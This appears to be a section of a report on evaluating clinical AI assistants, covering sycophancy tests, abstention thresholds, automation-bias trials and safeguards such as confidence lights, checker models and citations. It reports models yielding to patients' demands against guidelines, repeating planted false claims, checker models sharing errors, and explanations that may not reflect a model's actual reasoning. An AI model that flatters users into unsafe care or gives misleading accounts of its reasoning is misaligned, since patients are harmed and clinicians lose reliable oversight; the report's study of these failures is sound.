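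### False statements in the record and pressure from users

Confident wording in the text that models receive also affects them. A February 2026 study from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested nine language models with more than a million prompts. The test material included real discharge summaries with one false recommendation inserted, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Several models accepted the advice as ordinary guidance.

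Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that the models can "treat confident medical language as true by default". Mount Sinai's account leaves out the models' names and how often they repeated the false claims, so it can't help a hospital choose between products. But it does suggest a test in which the hospital plants a false allergy, dose or diagnosis (such as the false diabetes diagnosis in the Annie case) in copies of old charts and sees whether the assistant repeats it, flags it or leaves it out without comment. Leaving it out would be a poor result too, because an assistant that deletes whatever looks odd may also delete a rare but genuine diagnosis.

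The user can also push a model towards a wrong answer. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models from October 2025 in simulated emergency visits. Each model played a doctor and had instructions to follow the guideline. A second model played a patient who demanded something that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for an ordinary migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for a strained back. The patient kept pressing for ten exchanges.

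In 75 conversations each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never gave in to the patient, and Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. GPT-5 gave in 17% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47%. GPT-5 never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but agreed to the scan 52% of the time, so its average is misleading. Newer models weren't consistently more resistant. The patient's tactics of fear, persistence and claims about scientific studies worked about equally well.

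The scores are limited because the patient was wrong every time. A model that refused every request would have scored perfectly, but it would be dangerous when a patient correctly insisted that something had been missed. A hospital should include cases in its tests where the user's objection is right.

In a hospital product, the pressure is more likely to come from a clinician, such as a surgeon who asks, "He can stay on his apixaban until the evening before, can't he?" Results from simulated patients don't show how often an assistant would agree with her. A hospital can test this by asking the same question neutrally, with the right answer suggested, and with a wrong answer suggested. Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" is not a reliable check. Peng and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of challenge made models reverse their answers 46% of the time.

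### Setting a threshold for abstaining

If the confidence signal is good enough, the software can withhold any answer below a chosen level and tell the clinician that it has none. The right level depends on how bad an error would be. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs *L* points and no answer is worth 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, which is above zero only if:

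**p > L / (1 + L)**

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If an error does 9 times as much harm, the threshold is 90%, and if it does 99 times as much, the threshold is 99%. Using one threshold for the whole hospital would therefore be a mistake, since an error about a blood thinner can do far more harm than an error about an appointment.

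The formula works only if the assistant's confidence is calibrated. The overconfident assistant in the earlier example reported 95% confidence when it was right 80% of the time, so it would pass a 90% threshold that it should fail.

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers doesn't stop it from answering when it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question and tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 times as many points as a right answer earned, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and the models may behave differently on medical questions. Still, it would be safer to have separate software enforce the confidence threshold for answering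 than to rely on an instruction to the model.

Bentegeac and colleagues' results for GPT-4o show what a threshold can achieve. The table converts them to 1,000 examination questions.

| | No threshold | Threshold on stated percentage | Threshold on token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 890 | 587 | 703 |
| Wrong answers given | 110 | 29 | 14 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 303 | 187 |
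| Wrong answers withheld | 0 | 81 | 96 |

With the threshold on token probability, clinicians would see 96 fewer wrong answers and 187 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good, which is probably true of most treatment advice. The threshold on the stated percentage withholds more right answers and lets through twice as many wrong ones. Both thresholds may perform less well in use, since the researchers chose them to fit these questions.

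When a supplier doesn't provide token probabilities, checking whether the model's answers agree offers a similar trade-off. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* includes a simple version in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The published scores imply that this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers on SimpleQA from 28% of questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%.

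A hospital can set its own confidence cut-off by running the assistant on local cases, ranking the answers by confidence, and finding the lowest cut-off above which the rate of serious errors is acceptable for that use. It must then confirm the result on new cases, because the cut-off was chosen to fit the original ones. Only answered cases count towards this check, so an assistant that abstains 28% of the time needs about 420 cases to produce the 300 error-free answers needed to show that the rate is below 1%. The hospital should repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the model, since the same confidence score may then correspond to a different error rate.

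Clinicians also lose time when the assistant withholds an answer, which matters most in an emergency. If no confidence cut-off gives both an acceptable error rate and a useful number of answers, the assistant isn't suitable for that use. Showing uncertainty in a way that clinicians don't learn to ignore is a problem for interface design.

A confidence threshold also does little to catch omissions, the most common severe errors in NOHARM, because every measure here rates only what the assistant wrote. A discharge letter that leaves out the patient's apixaban can still pass any threshold, since every sentence in it may be true and have a high probability.

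## Testing whether clinicians catch the assistant's errors

Tests of the model alone can't show how many of its errors reach patients, because a clinician normally reads the output first. The invented example in the hazard calculation assumed that clinicians caught 80% of one model's errors and 30% of another's. To measure the real share, a hospital has to give clinicians output that contains known errors and count how many they catch.

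### Planting errors and scoring the results

The hospital can start with copies of old charts and the letters or advice the assistant produces from them. Reviewers correct this output until they agree it contains no serious errors, then plant errors from the hazard log in a second copy. For example, the second copy of a discharge letter might omit the instruction to restart apixaban. Planted errors should read as smoothly as the text around them, so the best ones are mistakes the assistant made in the local error test.

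Each case now has a clean version and a flawed one. The hospital assigns the versions at random, so that every clinician sees some of both and both versions of every case are used. This stops a hard case or a careless doctor from distorting the comparison. Some clinicians should also handle the same cases without the assistant, since otherwise the hospital can't tell whether the assistant's help outweighs its errors.

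Judges then score the final documents without knowing which version each clinician received. As the Annie case showed, they should score what the clinician saved. They should also count the correct statements that clinicians removed.

Estimating the catch rate for one kind of error to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 chances to catch it, for instance 20 clinicians who each encounter it five times. The uncertainty in this example will be larger than 10 points, because each clinician's five results tend to be similar.

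Choosing how many cases should contain an error is hard. At a realistic rate of 3%, a clinician would have to read about 170 letters to come across five errors. If half the letters contain errors, she will soon become suspicious and read more carefully than she would on the ward.

One compromise is to begin with a run of correct output. Dratsch and colleagues did this in a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated, not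 a language model, but the result suggests that seniority is not a reliable safeguard.

Researchers can also compare a strong assistant with a weak one instead of planting errors, so that every error is one a real model made. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest images in which GPT-5, given radiologists' written descriptions, was right 76% of the time, and GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right 27% of the time. But researchers can't choose which errors the clinicians see in such a test, so a rare but lethal one may never come up.

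### Two measures of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, the hospital asks the clinician for an answer, shows her the assistant's advice and asks again. Two shares then describe how she used the advice:

**correct advice adopted = times she switched to the right answer / times she was wrong and the advice was right**

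**wrong advice resisted = times she kept the right answer / times she was right and the advice was wrong**

The table shows an invented test with 1,000 decisions.

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong | Right | 270 | 189 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 42 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All decisions | | 1,000 | 861 |

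These clinicians adopted correct advice 70% of the time (189 of 270) and resisted wrong advice 60% of the time (42 of 70). The assistant helped overall, raising their accuracy from 70% to 86.1%, but the accuracy figures alone don't show that it also led them to abandon 28 right answers.

A hospital needs to measure both how often clinicians adopt the assistant's correct advice and how often they reject its wrong advice. A clinician who accepts everything will adopt all the wrong advice along with the correct advice, while one who ignores the assistant will miss all the correct advice. Training that makes clinicians more suspicious may get them to reject more wrong advice only by making them reject more correct advice too.

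Doses and risk estimates are numbers, so a clinician can move part of the way towards the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a standard measure for this, the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)**

If an anaesthetist first chooses 40 mg, the assistant suggests 80 mg and she settles on 50 mg, the weight is 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way towards the suggested dose. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards the advice, and a study of cancer risk in which general practitioners moved about 54%.

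Asking doctors for their own answer first may change the result, because a doctor who has already given a diagnosis may defend it. It also doesn't suit drafted documents, since a draft is meant to save the clinician from writing her own. For those, the hospital can count the planted errors that remain in the saved version.

### The trial by Qazi and colleagues

The most direct test of over-acceptance of a language model's advice is a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources.

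Half the physicians, chosen at random, received GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored it on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. According to MedPath, which reproduces the trial's registration, a reasonable alternative earned half the points of the best answer, so these scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses.

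The average across all six cases understates the effect of wrong answers, because only three of the cases contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases averaged 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest had no flawed advice to follow, so the loss was probably even larger among those who did consult it.

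The training didn't prevent all errors by these physicians. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The sample was small, the cases were fictitious, and GPT-4o is now an old model, though a newer model's errors may be just as hard to catch.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the assistant did net harm. It measured the 28-point gap between the effects of right and wrong advice, but a hospital also needs to know where unaided doctors would score within that gap. If right advice adds 10 points to an unaided doctor's score and wrong advice lowers it by 18, the assistant lowers the average score only when more than 36% of its advice is wrong (10/28). The trial's results fit equally well with a 2-point gain from right advice and a 26-point loss from wrong advice, which would reduce the limit to 7% (2/28).

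*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of more than 200 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. Correct advice made a right decision far more likely. The drop in accuracy may not be the same size when the advice is a language model's diagnosis.

### Would any wrong information do the same?

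Wrong information from any source might have lowered the physicians' scores. A misleading referral letter or a senior colleague's mistaken hunch can also lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. If a machine's mistakes are no more persuasive than these, the trial shows that bad information leads to bad diagnoses, but it provides little evidence that doctors place special trust in machines.

This is a good objection to the name "automation bias". To show that physicians trusted the advice because a machine had produced it, the study would have needed another group who received the same wrong advice but were told it came from a colleague or a textbook.

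Whether a colleague could have caused the same mistake matters less to a hospital deciding whether to deploy an assistant. A wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient either way. To calculate the hazard, the hospital needs to know how often clinicians accept the assistant's wrong answers, whatever the reason. An assistant can also mislead more doctors than a colleague can, since it may give the same wrong answer to every doctor who asks the same question.

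The cause does matter when the hospital chooses a remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, teaching them about AI's failures could help. If they tend to accept any plausible suggestion, it may work better to have them form their own view before they see the advice. The objection also suggests that it would be fairer to compare the assistant's advice with a colleague's, because a doctor who doesn't ask the assistant may ask a tired colleague, who is sometimes wrong too.

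### Time pressure

Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case, which is longer than a busy ward usually allows. Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by having 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, the experts had to hurry through half of the patches. The AI predicted a number from an image and was not a language model.

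The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But in about 7% of assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its faulty estimate. Time pressure made these errors larger, though not more frequent, and the experts relied more on the AI's estimates when rushed. More experienced experts relied on them less.

A figure like 7% is easy to misread unless you know what it is a percentage of. In the invented test above, clinicians gave up a right answer in 28 of 1,000 decisions, which is under 3%. But they were right and the advice was wrong in only 70 of those decisions, so they gave up a right answer in 40% of them. The 40% measures how well they resist wrong advice. A hospital comparing studies should therefore check the denominator of each percentage.

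The pathology result also suggests measuring how large clinicians' errors are under time pressure, as well as how often they occur. If a test only counts how often anaesthetists accept a wrong dose, a slight overdose and a tenfold overdose score the same.

Clinicians may also find it hard to learn from experience when to distrust an assistant, because feedback on a real ward is often slow and unclear. A surgeon whose patient has a stroke three weeks after discharge may never connect the stroke with a line the assistant left out of the discharge letter.

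### What reviewers catch in drafted documents

Checking a draft is a different task from making a diagnosis. The clinician often knows the patient already but has to compare many small statements with the chart. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of this kind of checking at a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled by staff from a standard template or drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had drafts from the model.

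| Planted by the model, not the researchers | In the drafts | Corrected by doctors | Still in the final record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Combining the two kinds of error gives a catch rate of 55%, which doesn't describe either kind. With only 22 errors of each kind, the true rates could be anywhere from about 60% to 95% for the additions and 11% to 50% for the abbreviations, but these ranges don't overlap.

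An addition, such as a symptom the child never had, is probably easier to catch because it conflicts with what the doctor remembers. A wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something that was in the chart, so the sentence seems familiar. In an adult's record, for example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and an anaesthetist would want to know which.

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they usually did more than click "approve". Yesil correctly concludes that edit counts don't prove safety. A doctor can edit a draft for style and still leave in a wrong diagnosis.

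Reassuringly, the trial's reviewers also found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. But zero in 58 drafted records is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The analysis also excluded 36 children, which could have affected the comparison if their records were unusual.

An earlier study at NYU Langone, a New York health system, examined the account of a patient's stay that forms the core of a discharge summary. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' accounts of 100 general-medicine admissions from December 2023 with drafts from an Epic tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten junior doctors spent 10 minutes on each chart and then had 3 minutes to improve each account, without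 being told who or what had written it.

The editors changed 31.5% of the text in the model's drafts and 44.8% in the physicians'. Senior doctors then made 200 paired comparisons of the edited drafts. They rated the model's drafts as more complete. When they judged which draft was freer of invented or wrong statements, they saw no difference in 129 comparisons, preferred the physician's draft in 52 and the model's in 19. In 43 of those 52, they rated the physician's draft only slightly better.

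Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that model drafts may lead hurried clinicians to leave more errors in the record. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the senior doctors rated only the edited versions. The model's drafts may have contained more errors to begin with, and the junior doctors may have caught the same share in both kinds of draft. Planting the same number of errors in every draft would have distinguished between the two explanations.

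The 3-minute limit may have exaggerated the problem, as Small and colleagues acknowledge, though clinicians on some wards have little more time than that. The older models could also handle only a limited amount of text at once, so the tool had to summarise its own summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need that workaround. NYU Langone has since linked each fact to its source note and plans a randomised trial, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review.

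### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians can also fail by rejecting advice that would have helped. A trial tested this with the 101 physicians who wrote plans for the NOHARM cases. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Wu and colleagues scored all 606 plans with the same harm-weighted method they used for the models.

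Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than leading models working alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians messaged GPT-5.4, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case. The transcripts show that GPT-5.4 made many appropriate recommendations that physicians left out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the advice they got from GPT-5.4.

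That last comparison matters because it means the physicians contributed something the model had missed. Combining the two would have given the best result, but the physicians discarded part of the benefit.

Some of what they left out may not have mattered much, since many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The earlier caveats about strict scoring and hypothetical patients also apply. But the same physicians scored higher when they had AI access, so these caveats can't explain the whole gap.

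Physicians who chose to use AI did better than those who didn't, but this comparison is less reliable because the groups may have differed in skill or in the difficulty of their cases. The trial gives good evidence that physicians neglect correct advice, but almost none about how well they resist wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors.

The same pattern appeared before GPT-5.4. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access gained almost nothing from its better answers.

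One proposed explanation, plausible in 2024, was that physicians lacked practice in prompting. The newer trial suggests this isn't the full explanation, since physicians left out useful recommendations that GPT-5.4 had produced.

Editing can also remove useful material. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in South Korea prepare discharge notes for 50 patients. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that notes written with the assistant scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness and notes written by hand scored 4.03, but the assistant's unedited drafts scored 4.34. This is weak evidence of harm, because the drop from editing is small and the doctors may have had good reasons to cut some details.

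### Is human review an adequate safeguard?

Many deployments are based on the view that a clinician who reads and signs the output is an adequate safeguard. The Stanford pilot of discharge summaries supports this view. According to epocrates, doctors received each draft with its statements linked to source notes and could use, edit or ignore it. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors, and reports significantly less burnout. The paediatric trial, which found no serious discrepancies, also supports this view.

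But the physicians who used the Stanford drafts were also the ones who reported the errors, so the pilot is better evidence that the drafts were useful than that their review made the drafts safe.

There is stronger evidence that review is a weak safeguard, at least for plausible errors. Doctors left 16 of 22 wrong abbreviation expansions in children's records, although they removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions. Trained physicians followed mistakes planted in GPT-4o's output, and senior heart surgeons approved answers that they rejected once they had seen the reference. Wu and colleagues add that workload and time pressure undermine review. Review still has some value, but a clinician's signature can't count as a control for every hazard in the log.

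Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla argue in a JAMA essay of August 2026 that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who correct it will probably make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their evidence. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, adding a person improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

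In the invented test of 1,000 decisions, the assistant alone was right 900 times and the assisted clinicians 861 times, because they corrected 42 of its errors but rejected 81 of its correct answers. Review improves on the assistant's accuracy only when corrections outnumber mistaken rejections, which becomes harder as the assistant makes fewer errors.

But accuracy counts every mistake equally. If the 42 corrections included several lethal doses and the 81 rejections were mostly unnecessary blood tests, the clinicians made patients safer while lowering the score. The essay also acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. In these cases, the AI receives all the relevant facts in writing, whereas a doctor at the bedside may know something that isn't in the chart, such as that the patient took her apixaban this morning. Two of the essay's writers also have a financial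 interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI.

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support doctors, not replace them. The NOHARM trial gives that position some support, because the physicians' and the model's contributions combined would have done better than either alone. For now, the case for helping clinicians use the advice better is therefore stronger than the case for removing them. That could change for narrow, repetitive tasks. In a 2023 trial cited in the essay, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

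A hospital can test all three views on its own cases by having the judges score the assistant's unedited output alongside the documents clinicians wrote with and without the assistant. This adds work for the judges but not for the clinicians taking the test. If the unedited output scores best, the hospital should check which correct statements clinicians removed, and only then consider reducing review. If clinicians miss most of the planted errors of one kind, such as a blood thinner left out of a summary, the hospital should add a control to the hazard log that doesn't depend on someone noticing the error.

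## Choosing safeguards that help clinicians notice errors

A hospital can prevent some errors without relying on anyone to notice them, for example by copying the drug list directly from the prescribing system. But a clinician has to judge whether the assistant's diagnosis or treatment plan is right. Training alone is a weak safeguard. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, physicians followed planted errors even after 20 hours of training.

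Developers have therefore tried changing what the assistant shows and when. A useful safeguard makes clinicians doubt wrong answers more than right ones, so a hospital should judge it by both measures of appropriate reliance.

### Warning signals

The most direct safeguard is a warning next to a doubtful answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one on 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could open ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One randomly chosen group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each case.

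The trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes how the light works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, so one of the three is checking its own advice. The software averages the ratings and shows a red light if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100% and orange if it is in between.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). In the 2025 trial, flawed advice in three of six cases lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of the loss. This is a rough guess, because the two trials used different models and the new trial had no group with error-free advice.

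The 7.6 points cover all six cases together, so they don't show whether the warnings also led physicians to reject some good advice. The trial also tested the accuracy reminder and the traffic light only together, so either one could have produced most of the benefit.

The inserted errors may have been easier for the checkers to catch than errors in a hospital would be, because none of the three models had made them. In ordinary use, the light would have to flag errors that GPT-5.1 had made, and GPT-5.1 would be rating its own answers.

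### When the checking models share the mistake

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same ones. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to 400 general prompts. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent checkers:

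**independent checkers = number of checkers / (1 + (number of checkers − 1) × average error correlation)**

For these three models, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The figures also imply that when one of the models was wrong, a second was wrong about 60% of the time. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors, and a checker that is right 92% of the time overall reviews them. The checker would miss about 8 of the errors if its mistakes were unrelated to the assistant's, but about 60 if their mistakes overlapped as much as these models' did.

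The overlap in errors could be larger or smaller for medical advice. But buying the checker from a different company is not enough to avoid it, because leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, but the small models were much less accurate.

When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Errors matched more often among more accurate models.

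*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) similarly reports that even when eight generated answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three question sets and 79% of the time on a much harder one. One partial remedy is to search for evidence against the agreed answer and ask the question again. On the three easier sets, this changed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones.

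Suppose 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the challenge changes 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. It would flag 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones, and miss the other 120 wrong ones. That may be worthwhile for a high-risk decision, but a hospital shouldn't assume an answer is safe because the challenge didn't change it.

Averaging the checkers' ratings can also hide a useful disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and the three ratings are 97%, 96% and 80%. The average is 91%, so the light is orange, even though one checker gave a much lower rating than the others. Basing the light on the lowest rating would turn it red, but would also cause more false alarms.

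Software that checks a model's answers often raises false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a tool that compares each claim in an answer with passages from heart guidelines. Only 45% to 51% of the claims it flagged were true hallucinations, and two checkers agreed only moderately. A clinician who checks flagged claims against the guidelines and finds nothing wrong about half the time may stop checking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites earlier research on this "alert fatigue" among physicians.

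The heart-guideline software made better use of its alarms by rewriting the flagged claims before the answer was final. The first drafts contained 284 true hallucinations, and only 32 final answers (1.7%) still contained a genuine error. A false alarm then uses some computing time instead of a clinician's attention, although an unnecessary rewrite could damage a correct sentence.

These safeguards don't deal well with missing information. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that models stay highly confident and still answer when a case lacks facts they need. If a patient takes apixaban but nobody has recorded it, every checker uses the same incomplete chart, and the light may give no warning.

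### Source citations

Many assistants link their answers to the source guideline or note so that clinicians can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this safeguard with CORA, an assistant that searches skin-disease guidelines and a textbook before answering. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital could host itself.

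Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Only one physician did worse with CORA than without it.

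Citations carried some real information. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated them saw support in at least one citation, and on 65.8% when they did not. It therefore made sense for physicians to give more weight to an answer that seemed to have support. The trouble came when CORA was wrong:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
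|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A citation on the right topic can look supportive even if it doesn't establish the answer. For example, an assistant might advise stopping apixaban one day before a spinal injection and cite a passage about minor skin surgery. The drug and the interval match, so a hurried anaesthetist could easily miss that the passage is about a different procedure.

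The gap between 34.8% and 92.0% is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few cases. But it doesn't prove that citations caused physicians to give up right answers, because the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, which would have made both the answers and their citations more convincing. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to judge its citations supportive.

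The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much of the overall improvement came from the citations, the advice itself or a second look at the question. The test also covered only the 45% of the original questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence. Clinicians would also ask questions for which it hadn't, and the citations for those would probably be weaker.

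A hospital can make citations easier to check by requiring the assistant to quote the exact sentence it relied on. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a way to test models on this with 222 invented clinical questions and four guidelines. Ordinary software can catch made-up quotations by checking that each one appears word for word in the source. A clinician still has to decide whether the quoted sentence applies to the patient. Chanda and colleagues also suggest telling the reader when the search found little relevant evidence.

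Citations do not help clinicians notice omissions, because they support only what the assistant wrote. For chart summaries, it might help to list the documents the assistant did not read, so that an anaesthetist can see, for example, that it missed a scanned letter from the heart clinic.

### Explanations of the assistant's reasoning

A model's explanation could help a clinician notice a mistake, such as a diagnosis that rests on a symptom the patient doesn't have, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

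*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023), an older experiment with a different kind of AI, tested hospital clinicians on written cases of acute breathing failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but deliberately biased predictions lowered it by 11.3, and explanations did not reverse this drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations clearly showed the AI relying on irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

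Those explanations showed which features the AI had used, and a written argument might be easier to judge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases with scans, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

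Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot GPT-4's errors. Their detailed results give only weak support for that:

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
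| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists who saw that reasoning received better advice. They still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but not in a comparison restricted to cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong. That comparison dropped many of the informative cases, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

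The list of five diagnoses looks like the worst format for helping clinicians catch errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers stop looking for other possibilities because a long list seems complete. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, so a different set of cases could change the figures considerably.

An explanation also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that a model can reach an answer by a shortcut and then produce a plausible explanation for it. A clinician who finds no fault with that explanation has not checked the shortcut, which may still fail on an unusual patient.

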